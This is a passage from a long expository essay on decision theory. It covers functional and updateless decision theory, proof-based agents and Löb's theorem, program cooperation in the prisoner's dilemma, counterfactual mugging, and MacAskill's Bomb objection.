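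The agent finds mappings with the methods people already use to judge whether two programs do the same job. She can compare their code, or run both on many inputs and look for one where their outputs differ. She can also test a supposed predictor in randomized trials, which would expose one who relies on a gene. Nobody has proposed a mapping between the US economy and a person's decisions that the person could exploit.

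Newcomb's problem shows how the weighting works. Let q be the probability that the predictor's process maps onto the agent's, and let b be her baseline probability that box B is full. The two options are then worth

One box: q × 1,000,000 + (1 − q) × b × 1,000,000

Baseline (two boxes): b × 1,000,000 + 1,000

If b is 0.5, one-boxing has the higher expected value whenever q is above 0.002. This makes the objection about sudden switches much weaker. q can rise gradually as predictors become more sophisticated, and the advice changes when one expected value overtakes the other. EDT's advice also changes at a threshold as the predictor's accuracy rises.

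However, the formula can make an agent alternate between one-boxing and two-boxing. If she already expects to take one box, she will think that B is almost certainly full. With b at 0.9995, even a certain mapping gives one-boxing only $1,000,000, while the baseline is $1,000,500, so she goes back to two-boxing. She then expects B to be empty, which makes the mapping worth using again. Ordinary FDT avoids this cycle by changing the forecast along with the act, however confident the agent is. Pragmatic FDT needs a rule for what she should believe when she calculates the baseline.

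Its author accepts that the advice changes more than once as predictors improve. The agent takes both boxes against a predictor who goes by nationality. She usually does the same against a shrewd human judge of character, because a gut feeling tracks her reasoning only loosely. She takes one box against a machine that simulates her, but if she becomes clever enough to tell whether she is inside the simulation, she takes one box there and both in reality. The verdict about the human judge is hard to reconcile with the weighting rule, since the prize is a thousand times larger than the sure $1,000, and even a slight connection between her reasoning and the prediction should then favor taking one box.

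Pragmatic FDT answers the charge of emptiness by relying only on mappings that the agent finds. Two agents may therefore rightly decide differently if one finds a mapping that the other misses, and an agent who finds none follows CDT. The author also concedes that a predictor could defeat the method by rewarding the agent for making her second-best choice. These limits seem reasonable for a working procedure, but the method doesn't explain what the right choice depends on, independently of anyone's ability to discover it.

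Some defenders of FDT offer a simpler test for the calculators, which counts two processes as linked if learning the output of one helps to work out the output of the other. The test is useless for sums whose answers everyone knows, but it can apply to an agent who is still deciding, because she does not yet know her own output. If she can prove that her twin's program is the same as hers with the symbols exchanged, she can assume that she cooperates and work out what he would choose.

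### Agents that search for proofs

That test suggests using logic to find the connections. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that does this, a proof-based version of UDT. It receives a description of its own algorithm and of its environment, and lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome in turn, it goes through its options and looks for a proof that choosing the option implies the outcome. It takes the first option for which it finds such a proof. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers.

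In one example, a researcher has a program's source code and can release a virus that would cost the program $150 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the program would pay $100 million to disable it. The possible outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150. The program first looks for a proof that paying leads to 0, but there is none, because the researcher would foresee the payment and release the virus. It then finds a proof that refusing leads to 0, so it refuses. Nobody has to tell the program where its copies are, because the proof contains that information, however the researcher's version of the algorithm is written.

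The method works only where such proofs exist, which rules out most situations involving chance. No real computer could always tell whether such a proof exists. Good prediction can also hurt the program. In a game devised by Vladimir Slepnev, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10, and each receives their own number in dollars if the two numbers add up to 10 or less. If a person writes 9, trusting the program to predict this, the program can do no better than write 1.

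A deeper problem is that in PA, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. Once the program can prove that an algorithm will not choose some option, it can therefore also prove that choosing that option would lead to the best outcome, or to the worst. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, an algorithm always returns "low", but the program may pick "medium" as its best choice.

### The five-and-ten problem

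A program that evaluates itself can have the same problem. Suppose it can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its only goal is to maximize money. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. With enough time to search, it finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though the procedure looks foolproof.

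The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. It states that if PA proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then PA proves P. Let P be the statement "if the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose that P is provable. With enough time, the program finds the proof.
2. Since 5 is more than 0, it takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
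3. It does not take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. PA can prove all of this from the program's source code.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The program finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every step of the proof is valid. The program takes the smaller bill because it has proved that the larger one is worthless, and that conclusion is true only because the program takes the smaller bill. Philosophers of the subject call this a spurious proof. Considering the shortest proofs first would help here, but in a more complicated environment the spurious proof may be the shortest. Making the program somewhat uncertain about the situation often doesn't help either, because the same argument can still work within the cases it considers likely.

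One remedy is the "chicken rule", which stops the program from proving what it will do. If the program proves that it will not take an action, it immediately takes that action, so no such proof can exist if Peano arithmetic is consistent. Soares and Fallenstein's procedure has similar protection when it evaluates itself, because it would choose any option it had proved it would not choose.

### What Troll Bridge adds

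*Troll Bridge* presents results by Sam Eisenstat showing that these protections can fail in another way. A program can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or stay put for a payoff of 0. If it crosses and PA is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10. The program takes the action with the highest utility it can prove, a design that avoids the usual spurious proofs.

Suppose the program crosses even though it has proved that crossing leads to −10. It must also have proved that crossing leads to something better, or it would have stayed. PA has then proved conflicting things, so PA is inconsistent and the troll blows up the bridge. Therefore, if PA proves that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing leads to −10, and the program stays.

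Staying is defensible for a program that acts only on proofs, because PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. The reasoning is harder to defend, since the program is certain the bridge would explode when it should be unsure. In a version with probabilities, this certainty leads to a clear mistake. The agent maximizes expected utility and follows a chicken rule, which makes it cross if it gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll punishes the agent only for crossing because of this rule. The agent should weigh a small risk of explosion against a gain of 10, but it concludes by the same argument that crossing means an explosion. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion lowered its utility by only a millionth of a unit.

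Occasional random crossings don't solve the problem if the troll punishes those too. One kind of learning agent may cross safely many times, then discover the argument and never cross again. So the chicken rule blocks one kind of circular proof but allows another, and dropping the rule would bring back the much more common five-and-ten problem.

Demski (2021), in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, looks for a way between the two. He argues that a bettor could exploit an agent whose estimate of what an act would bring differs from what she expects given that she does it. This favours EDT, which makes the two equal by definition. But EDT fails at the bridge, so he proposes that the two estimates should agree in real situations, with neither calculated from the other. The agent could then suppose that she has proved crossing disastrous and still estimate that crossing is worth 10. She would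 cross, PA would not have to be inconsistent, and the bridge would hold, so the circular argument would never start. The proposal identifies which step of that argument to reject, but Demski had not worked out rules that would make the two estimates agree where they should, so an agent could not yet follow it.

### Cooperation by proof

Suppose two programs play a prisoner's dilemma once, and each can read the other's source code first. The simplest cooperative program, called CliqueBot, cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. Critch (2016) notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one copy makes the two programs defect against each other.

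Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied programs that ask how the opponent behaves. FairBot cooperates if it can prove in PA that the opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Two FairBots might seem stuck, each waiting for a proof about the other. In fact they cooperate, even if their code differs. Let A mean that the first cooperates, let B mean that the second does, and write □ for "PA proves that":

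□A → B, because the second FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of A

□B → A, because the first does the same with B

□(A and B) → (A and B), which follows from the two lines above

By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate. No program can exploit FairBot as long as PA proves only truths. Barasz and colleagues show that the result still holds when the two programs are written in different languages, and even when their axioms differ in some ways.

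FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could safely defect. To cooperate, PrudentBot must meet FairBot's condition and also prove, from PA and the assumption that PA is consistent, that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the unconditional cooperator.

These proofs assume that the programs can search without limit. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited time and memory, so this kind of cooperation does not require an ideal reasoner. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) built on that work and checked their results in the proof assistant Lean. Their DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation within a fixed length, and it cooperates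 with itself if the limit is large enough.

They also settled how DupocBot plays against CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. CupodBot is DupocBot with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped throughout, so the two are related much like the two calculators. Swapping the words in a proof about one gives an equally long proof about the other, so they must make opposite choices when they meet. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates. Two programs can therefore match perfectly after relabelling but act differently, and an agent who finds such a match has to check which of her choices corresponds to which of the other's.

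Proof-based cooperation partly solves the problem of sameness. FairBot doesn't need to decide whether its opponent runs the same algorithm, because a proof about the opponent's behaviour is enough. But it also doesn't compare what would happen if its own output were different, as FDT requires. It follows a rule that its programmer can have chosen for entirely causal reasons, since an opponent that reads the code will respond to it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the FairBot theorem a proof of concept, and notes that programs can be transparent to one another in a way that humans cannot. An agent facing Newcomb's predictor usually has no source code to read and no proof of how the forecast depends on her, so she needs another way to judge whether it does.

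## How updateless theories choose a policy in advance

FairBot and similar agents derive how an opponent's behaviour depends on their own. In the simplest form of UDT, this dependence is given, and the agent compares whole policies using the probabilities she had before observing anything. The theory began with two posts on the forum LessWrong, which the *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 2009. In March, Vladimir Nesov described a problem called counterfactual mugging, and in August, Wei Dai proposed a decision procedure that handles it.

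### Worlds, situations and policies

The forum post *SUDT* reduces the theory to a few ingredients:

- possible worlds ω, each with a prior probability P(ω)
- situations s in which the agent might have to decide, each made up of everything she then perceives and remembers
- a set of available actions for each situation
- policies π, each of which assigns an action π(s) to every situation s
- an outcome o(ω, π) for every combination of a world and a policy, and a utility u for every outcome

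The agent chooses the policy with the highest value of

EU(π) = Σ P(ω) × u(o(ω, π))

The sum covers all worlds and is not conditioned on any observation. She uses her observation only afterwards, to look up the action her policy assigns to it. The outcome in a world can depend on her whole policy, including parts she never carries out there. A predictor in one world can therefore respond to what she would do in a situation that arises only in another.

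Each world has to specify the outcome of every chance event that might matter. A reader of the post asked about a coin that a predictor tosses only after seeing what the agent does. The simplest answer is for each world to include how that coin would land if the predictor tossed it.

Leaving observations out of the sum usually makes no difference. Suppose that exactly one situation arises in each world, and that the outcome there depends only on what the agent does in it. Grouping the worlds by situation turns the sum into

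EU(π) = Σ P(s) × E(u | s, π(s))

which runs over situations. Each term now contains a single action, so the agent can maximize the terms one at a time. An agent who updates on s and then picks the best action does exactly the same. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* accordingly says that the two methods give identical policies in normal problems.

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and she scores the logarithm of the probability she gave to the colour that appears. An agent who never updates can still use what she sees in the draws, because her policy has an entry for "one red ball so far" that affects her score only in the sequences that begin with red. The second ball is also red in 4/9 of those sequences, so the best entry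 is 4/9, the same probability she would give after updating.

### Counterfactual mugging

The two methods disagree when someone responds to a part of the policy that the agent does not carry out. In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), an honest and reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000 only if she would have paid on tails. The agent is deciding whether to pay after the coin has landed tails.

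There are two worlds, heads and tails. The agent makes a decision in only one situation, when Omega asks her to pay, so she has two policies:

EU(pay) = ½ × 10,000 + ½ × (−100) = $4,950

EU(refuse) = ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = $0

UDT's formula clearly recommends paying. CDT and EDT agents refuse because, once they know the coin landed tails, they rule out heads and compare losing $100 with losing nothing. Philosophers dispute whether an agent should pay when the money can no longer bring her anything.

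Paying can be the better policy even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. If Omega predicts her answer correctly with probability r, whichever answer that is, paying is worth r × $5,000 − $50 and refusing is worth (1 − r) × $5,000. Paying is better when r exceeds 0.505. As in Newcomb's problem, a weak connection between the prediction and the choice is enough because the prize is much larger than the payment.

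CDT and EDT agents would often have agreed to pay if asked earlier. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* calls this dynamic inconsistency, which was a main reason for developing UDT. The two kinds of agent differ in how late they would still commit to paying. Suppose Omega predicts the agent by scanning her and running a simulation. A CDT agent would commit before the scan, because the commitment would then affect the simulation. After the scan she would refuse to commit, even if she did not yet know how the coin had landed. An EDT agent who regards her choice as evidence about the simulation would commit at any time before she learned the result. A UDT agent needs no commitment, because she gives the same answer whenever Omega asks.

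An observation can also make a world very unlikely without ruling it out. *SUDT* discusses a case from the forum user Psy-Kosh, in which Omega puts a million people in separate rooms and tosses a coin with a 1/1000 chance of heads. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks all of them to choose "heads" or "tails", and if it lands tails, Omega asks one of them at random. If everyone asked names the side that came up, something wonderful happens to the whole world. Otherwise, Omega destroys the world. They all want the same outcome, so nobody has to decide whose welfare the utility function should count.

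If all of them plan to say "heads", they succeed with probability 0.001. If n of them plan to say "tails", where n is at least 1, they succeed with probability 0.999 × n/1,000,000. This probability is highest, at 0.999, when everyone plans to say "tails", so that is the best policy.

Someone whom Omega asks was certain to be asked on heads but had only a one in a million chance of it on tails, so after updating she considers heads about a thousand times more likely than tails. If she also expects the others to reason as she does, she will conclude that they should all say "heads". A group that follows this reasoning fails 999 times in 1,000. Her probability for heads may be correct as a belief, but it is a mistake to combine it with the assumption that her choice determines everyone's while ignoring the worlds in which Omega asks someone else.

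### From single outputs to whole policies

Dai's 2009 version of the theory compared single outputs, not yet whole policies. It describes the agent as a program, S, which receives an input X and returns an output Y, and the physical universe as a larger program that runs S, perhaps in several places. The larger program may also run other programs that always give the same output as S, or whose output depends on S's in some other way. When S receives X, it works out how the larger program would run for each possible output S could return on X.

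The agent may not know which program her universe is, so Dai lets her consider a whole list of them. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of an output as

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

Here E is one way for all the programs on the list to run, and U(E) is its utility. M, which Dai calls a mathematical intuition, is a function that gives the probability of E if S were to return Y on X. Dai did not explain how M should work, and described reasoning under mathematical uncertainty as an open problem.

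This is UDT 1.0. As in the FDT formula, X identifies which output the agent is setting and is not used as evidence. Dai points out that the agent need not assign zero probability to a program that its input rules out. If the program never runs S on X and does not depend on the result in any other way, it adds the same amount to every option, so it cannot affect the comparison.

The 2010 post *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)* dropped Dai's earlier assumption that an agent who chose the best output for each input would end up with the best policy. The problem arises with two copies of an agent, numbered 1 and 2, who cannot communicate. Each copy sees its own number and chooses A or B. If they choose differently, each receives $10, and otherwise neither receives anything. Both want to maximize the total.

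| Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

Under UDT 1.0, copy 1 evaluates what would happen if S returned A on input 1. The result depends on what S returns on input 2, which may be different. If copy 1 assigns equal probability to A and B on input 2, both of its options have an expected total of $10. Copy 2 faces the same tie. If the program breaks ties alphabetically, both copies choose A and win nothing.

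Under UDT 1.0, both copies would choose correctly if copy 1 already expected copy 2 to choose B and copy 2 already expected copy 1 to choose A. But assuming these expectations builds the solution into the mathematical intuition without explaining how the agent could reach it.

UDT 1.1 applies the same kind of formula to the whole mapping f from inputs to outputs:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

The agent finds the mapping with the highest value, f*, and returns f*(X). In the numbered-copies case two mappings tie, but the tie is harmless because the copies do not use their numbers until they have chosen a mapping. They therefore perform the same calculation and break the tie the same way. If they settle on "A for 1, B for 2", each copy then looks up its own number. McAllister notes that an agent who remembers f* never needs to calculate expected utilities again.

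UDT 1.0 can also lead to a poor result when the best one is obvious. In an example from LessWrong, someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers her $10 or $20. She gets the amount she picks only if a simulation of her, shown the other side of the coin, picks the same amount. Let q be her prior probability that she would pick $10 on tails. When she sees heads, her expected payoff under UDT 1.0 is 10q dollars for picking $10 and 20(1 − q) dollars for picking $20. If q is 0.9, these are $9 and $2, so she picks $10. If she has the same expectation about heads, she picks $10 on tails too, and both expectations turn out to be correct. UDT 1.1 compares the four possible mappings from coin result to choice and selects the one that picks $20 in both cases.

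The improvement requires much more calculation. An agent with two options in each of 20 situations has 40 outputs to evaluate under UDT 1.0, but more than a million mappings under UDT 1.1. She can avoid this extra work when her choice in one situation doesn't affect the value of her options in another, because choosing the best output in each situation then gives the best policy. Counterfactual mugging contains only one decision, so the agent pays under both versions.

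### What it means to suppose a policy

The toy version of UDT must be given a function that specifies the outcome of every policy in every world, and supplying this function can settle the hardest part of a problem in advance. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), by the forum user AlephNeil, applies UDT to the smoking lesion. Because a UDT agent regards her decision program as hers to choose, AlephNeil removes the link between the lesion and her decision, and she smokes. One reader liked the post but felt that this step was close to cheating.

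An agent might hope to avoid such choices by starting from ordinary probabilities and conditioning on each policy. *The Happy Dance Problem* shows why this does not work. An agent may receive a pile of money. If she does, she can perform an embarrassing dance, which has no effect on whether she gets the money. Money without the dance is worth $1,000, money with the dance is worth $900, and no money is worth $0. She starts with these probabilities:

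- no money: 0.5
- money and a dance: 0.4
- money and no dance: 0.1

The sensible policy is not to dance. Her chance of getting the money is 0.5 either way, so the expected value in advance is $450 if she dances and $500 if she doesn't.

She could try to represent the policy of dancing by the statement "either there is no money or I dance". Conditioning on this rules out only the case of money without a dance. Her probability of money and a dance rises to 0.4/0.9, or 0.444, and the expected utility is $400. The policy of not dancing becomes "either there is no money or I don't dance". Conditioning on this rules out the case of money and a dance. Her probability of money is then only 0.1/0.6, or about 0.167, and the expected utility is about $167. She concludes that she should dance. The statement for not dancing made money unlikely only because she had expected to dance if she got it.

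She could instead hold the probability of getting money fixed and change only the probability that she dances once she has it. This gives the right values of $450 and $500. But this method fails in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem because it holds fixed the probability that the box is full, which her choice on seeing a full box should affect.

The three probabilities above do not show which kind of problem she is in. To tell them apart, she also needs to know what she would have done with the money in the worlds where she does not get it:

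| | Would dance, money | Would dance, no money | Would not dance, money | Would not dance, no money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money does not depend on her policy | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A predictor rewards dancers | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Both rows fit the original probabilities, but they support opposite policies. In the first row, conditioning on "would dance" gives a 0.5 chance of money and a value of $450, compared with $500 for "would not dance". In the second row, the chance of money is 0.8 for people who would dance and 0.2 for people who wouldn't, so the values are $720 and $200.

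*The Happy Dance Problem* proposes adding facts of this kind to the agent's model, as statements about what her code would do on each possible input. Such a statement can be true even in worlds where she never receives that input. This fixes the calculation, but the post acknowledges that it does not explain where the agent gets her beliefs about how these facts correlate with everything else.

One commenter objected that an updateless agent would never dance, so she should not start with a probability of 0.4 that she will. The author conceded that the example had overlooked this, but replied that an agent using the faulty method can make her own mistaken expectation come true. If she begins almost certain that she will dance, ruling out the dance leaves almost no chance of money, so she dances. Her expectation then turns out to be right, so a better estimate of her own behaviour would not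 help her.

LessWrong describes UDT as closer to EDT than to CDT, because Dai's version considers what to expect given an output instead of cutting the output off from its causes. It also quotes Nate Soares as saying that Dai doesn't endorse FDT's graphs and hopes for an approach based on conditioning under logical uncertainty. Happy Dance is a problem for that approach, because conditioning gives the right answer only if the agent already has probabilities for her policies. FDT has a similar problem, because someone must supply its graph.

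### Meacham's and Barnett's theories

Academic philosophers have developed related theories in which the agent also evaluates ways of deciding before she evaluates acts. Barnett discusses one that the philosopher Christopher Meacham published in 2010, called cohesive expected utility theory. Meacham regarded it as a defect in a theory if its followers act differently from how they would have bound themselves to act, given the chance. The agent therefore picks a comprehensive strategy, which assigns an act to every possible decision problem. A decision problem here consists of an agent's probabilities, her utilities and her available acts. She maximizes

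EU(π) = Σ Cr(ICrᵢ) × Σ ICrᵢ(o : π) × U(o)

The inner sum is the expected utility of strategy π, calculated with one candidate set of initial probabilities, ICrᵢ. Initial probabilities are those the agent should have if she had no evidence. She may be unsure what they are, so the outer sum weights each candidate's result by her current probability that the candidate is correct, Cr(ICrᵢ). The colon does not specify whether outcomes depend on the strategy causally or evidentially.

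Meacham's agent thus goes back to a point before she had any evidence. A UDT agent goes back only to the prior she was designed with, which may already contain much information about the world. If her designers knew how a coin had landed and built that into her prior, she would not pay Omega for the sake of the case where it landed the other way. Meacham's agent would set that knowledge aside. Barnett cites an objection by the philosopher Preston Greene, who thinks Newcomb's problem calls for reasoning from an earlier time but sees no reason to discard evidence as well.

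Barnett's own proposal, policy-based causal decision theory, keeps closer to CDT. The agent's graph contains a node for her policy, with an arrow to her act and another to anything that predicts or copies her. She evaluates an act by setting the policy node:

EU(a) = Σ Cr(o | do(policy = "take a in this problem")) × U(o)

All the arrows in the graph are causal. The policy node stands for the earliest physical object that implements the agent's way of deciding. For an artificial agent, this is her original source code. She one-boxes in Newcomb's problem because the predictor examined her after her policy was in place, so her policy caused the forecast.

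Barnett compares two versions of the twin prisoner's dilemma to show where this approach differs from UDT. In the first, a professor writes an algorithm on a whiteboard and two students each build an agent that follows it. The writing on the board is the policy node for both agents, so changing it changes both, and they cooperate. In the second, the professor asks the students to build agents using their favourite decision theory, and they independently write the same algorithm. Each agent has its own policy node, so Barnett's agent holds the other's choice fixed and defects. A UDT agent cooperates in both versions because the two algorithms are logically linked.

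The theories also disagree about which observations to ignore. Choosing a policy does not by itself require the agent to ignore anything. In Barnett's version of counterfactual mugging, the agent could set her policy while taking it as given that the coin landed tails, in which case she would refuse to pay. Barnett adds a rule that she should not condition on anything that happened between the fixing of her policy and her act. Since the coin landed in that interval, she treats it as random and pays. The rule does not cover earlier events, so if Omega had tossed the coin before anyone wrote her code, she could apparently take the result into account and refuse. A UDT agent whose prior gave both results equal probability would still pay.

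Barnett also defines policies much more narrowly than UDT does, counting two as different only if they assign different acts to the present problem. Barnett defends this with a case about a gym membership. The membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. She gets $100 off if she registered last year, but she can't remember whether she did. If p is her probability that she registered, joining has an expected value of 100p − 50 dollars, so she should join only if p is at least one half. If her policy covered both registering and joining, the best policy would be to do both, and she might join even when she had almost certainly forgotten to register. The narrow definition avoids this, but it makes the theory more like UDT 1.0 than UDT 1.1. Barnett's agent would probably have the same trouble as UDT 1.0 with the numbered copies, because choosing what she does as copy 1 doesn't determine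 what copy 2 does.

| | What a policy covers | Which probabilities she uses | What varies with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDT 1.1 | Every input | Her prior | Anything logically linked to it |
| Meacham | Every decision problem | Those she should have without evidence | Left open |
| Barnett | The present problem | Her current ones, ignoring events after her policy was fixed | Only what it causes |

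### A program that evaluates policies

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small program that compares policies in this way. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards, usually on the assumption that the environment responds only to its actions. Infra-Bayesianism also allows environments that respond to the program's policy. When the program cannot assign probabilities to its hypotheses, it judges each policy by its expected reward under the worst hypothesis for that policy.

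When an observation rules out some possibilities, this program keeps a record of them and adds the value a policy would have earned there to the policy's score. An ordinary learner discards them. In counterfactual mugging, the paying policy would gain ½ × $10,000 from the excluded heads branch and lose ½ × $100 on the tails branch. The total is still $4,950 after the coin has landed, so the program would pay for the same reason as a UDT agent.

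Aryal and colleagues tested the program on Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The program chooses a probability p of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy α reads p and forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The average reward is therefore

10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p)

Raising p, the probability of taking one box, from 0 to 1 changes the expected payoff by 20α − 11, where α is the predictor's accuracy. The change is positive when α is greater than 0.55. Lewis's formula gives the same threshold when the large prize is ten times the small one. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes at each level of accuracy, the program took both boxes when α was below 0.55 and one box when it was above. At exactly 0.55, every policy has an expected payoff of $5.50.

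The program was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at the start, so it had nothing to learn in this test. It only had to calculate the value of each policy correctly and choose the best. Aryal and colleagues cite earlier work showing that programs that learn the value of each action from experience may never reach the best policy in such an environment. Their program avoids that difficulty because its model already contains the predictor's rule for responding to p.

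## Whether to keep to a policy when it can only cost

An agent who chooses policies by their value in advance will sometimes find that keeping to the best one can only hurt her. In counterfactual mugging, she hands over $100 after losing a coin toss. In MacAskill's Bomb case, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, she loses her life.

### The Bomb case

The agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to predict this choice. If she predicted Right, she put a bomb in Left; otherwise she put nothing there. Her predictions were wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right and put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and has a happy life, and nobody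 will ever predict the agent's choices again.

Suppose the predictor forecast what the agent would do on finding the note and the bomb, and that the agent would take Left for nothing if it were empty. Let ε be the error rate, 10⁻²⁴, and suppose she would pay up to $1 billion to avoid burning. In advance, the two policies are worth

EU(Left despite the bomb) = −ε × 1,000,000,000 = −$10⁻¹⁵

EU(Right if there is a bomb) = −(1 − ε) × 100 ≈ −$100

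Once she has read the note, the two acts are worth

Left = −$1,000,000,000

Right = −$100

FDT and UDT use the first pair and recommend Left, while CDT and EDT use the second and recommend Right. Left is the better policy as long as burning is less bad than losing about $10²⁶.

Such tiny probabilities and terrible outcomes are hard to think about, and one commenter on MacAskill's essay proposed replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. With a 1% error rate, the expected cost calculated in advance is $10 for the policy of taking Left and $99 for the policy of taking Right. The outcome is less horrible than in Bomb, but the same objection applies, because an agent who finds the fine in Left will still pay $1,000 when she could have paid $100.

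MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must respect his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act would lead to should choose the act with the highest payoff. Some Bayesians say that nobody should be certain of an empirical fact, and he answers that a similar principle would cover near-certainty.

The principle also forbids some acts that many people approve of. In a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds the agent dying in the desert. He reads people well, and he will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 when they arrive. Once she is in town, paying gains her nothing, so Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to keep the money. But if the driver foresees that she will keep it, he will leave her in the desert.

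Someone could want to pay the driver and still take Right. The hitchhiker pays for a rescue she has received, whereas the agent facing the bomb is in the one case in a trillion trillion where the policy failed. But this difference doesn't matter in a theory that ranks policies by their value in advance, so anyone who would make both choices needs another reason to pay the driver, such as gratitude or the value of keeping one's word.

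### Replies to the objection

MacAskill quotes Abram Demski's remark that FDT is supposed to maximize expected utility by the prior for the decision problem at hand. MacAskill objects that this would absurdly require an agent whose prior favoured avocado sandwiches to choose avocado even after learning that she prefers hummus. The objection fails because choosing whichever sandwich she turns out to prefer is itself a policy, and it does best by the prior. Bomb is different because the predictor responds to what the agent would do on seeing a bomb.

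Defenders also compare the agent to a gambler who loses despite odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favor, or to a passenger who wasn't foolish to board a plane that crashed. But unlike the passenger after the crash, the agent can still take Right. The comparison shows that Left was a good policy to have, which MacAskill can accept. To show that the agent should now take Left, defenders also need the premise that an act is right whenever it belongs to the best policy.

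One argument for that premise is from reflective consistency. A CDT agent who could choose her future decision theory would often choose FDT, while an FDT agent would keep FDT. If a good theory should not give its followers reason to replace it, this counts against CDT. The same reasoning supports paying in counterfactual mugging, because CDT and EDT agents would often have chosen to pay if asked early enough.

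Critics answer that this covers only muggings that have not been set up yet. An agent who has learned that the coin landed tails made no such choice beforehand. She would be glad to discover that she had never been committed to paying, whereas in Newcomb's problem she would be glad to discover that she had been committed to taking one box, because the million would then be there. MacAskill adds that the best theory to adopt depends on what the world is like, since any other theory is better than FDT in a world that burns followers of FDT at the stake. Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss such cases as unfair because the outcome depends on more than the agent's behaviour, but MacAskill objects that they never define fairness precisely.

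A related defence rests on what the agent would have committed to if she had thought about the case in time. It assumes that a commitment she would have made binds her as much as one she did make, which is a strong assumption when keeping it means burning to death. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys philosophers' arguments for the less demanding idea that a rational agent can stick to a plan against her present preferences. Some argue that it can be rational not to reopen a settled question, and others that an agent may act on a beneficial way of deliberating even when it goes against her preferences. The first kind of argument does not help in Bomb, because MacAskill's agent never settled the question.

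Another reply is that the agent may herself be the predictor's simulation. If the simulated agent also sees a bomb, she cannot tell whether she is simulated or real, and by taking Left in the simulation she would keep the bomb out of the real Left box. This reply requires the simulation to be conscious and to care about the real person. A comment on MacAskill's essay considers a selfish agent, who takes Right because she will vanish whatever she picks if she is simulated, and Left will burn her if she is real. In its usual form, UDT cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person is "me".

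The same comment points out that MacAskill does not specify what the simulation sees. If it sees that Left is empty, the predictor responds only to what the agent does in that case, so her best policy is to take Left if it is empty and Right if it holds a bomb. The expected cost of this policy, calculated in advance, is $100 × 10⁻²⁴, and UDT and CDT both recommend Right if Left holds a bomb. The objection therefore requires a predictor who forecasts what the agent does when she sees the bomb.

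Finally, some defenders compare Bomb with extortion. A criminal can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. Refusing would cost the company far more than $100, but it would also leave the criminal with the expense and risk of a failed attack. The criminal therefore forecasts each company's response and attacks only the companies expected to pay. A company that always refuses is almost never attacked. It will occasionally lose its data because of a mistaken forecast, but few people would call its policy irrational.

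The comparison assumes an opponent with a stake in the outcome, but MacAskill gives his predictor no motive. The company also has an ordinary causal reason to refuse, because other criminals may hear whether it paid. If the company will close tomorrow and nobody will ever hear what it did, refusing looks almost as strange as taking Left. The question is whether a plan must be what game theorists call subgame-optimal, meaning that each part of it would still be the best choice when the time came to carry it out. Demski describes UDT, for games with one player, as what remains when this requirement is dropped. The comparison therefore connects Bomb to an old dispute about threats and promises but doesn't settle it.

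### Reading the theory as one of commitment

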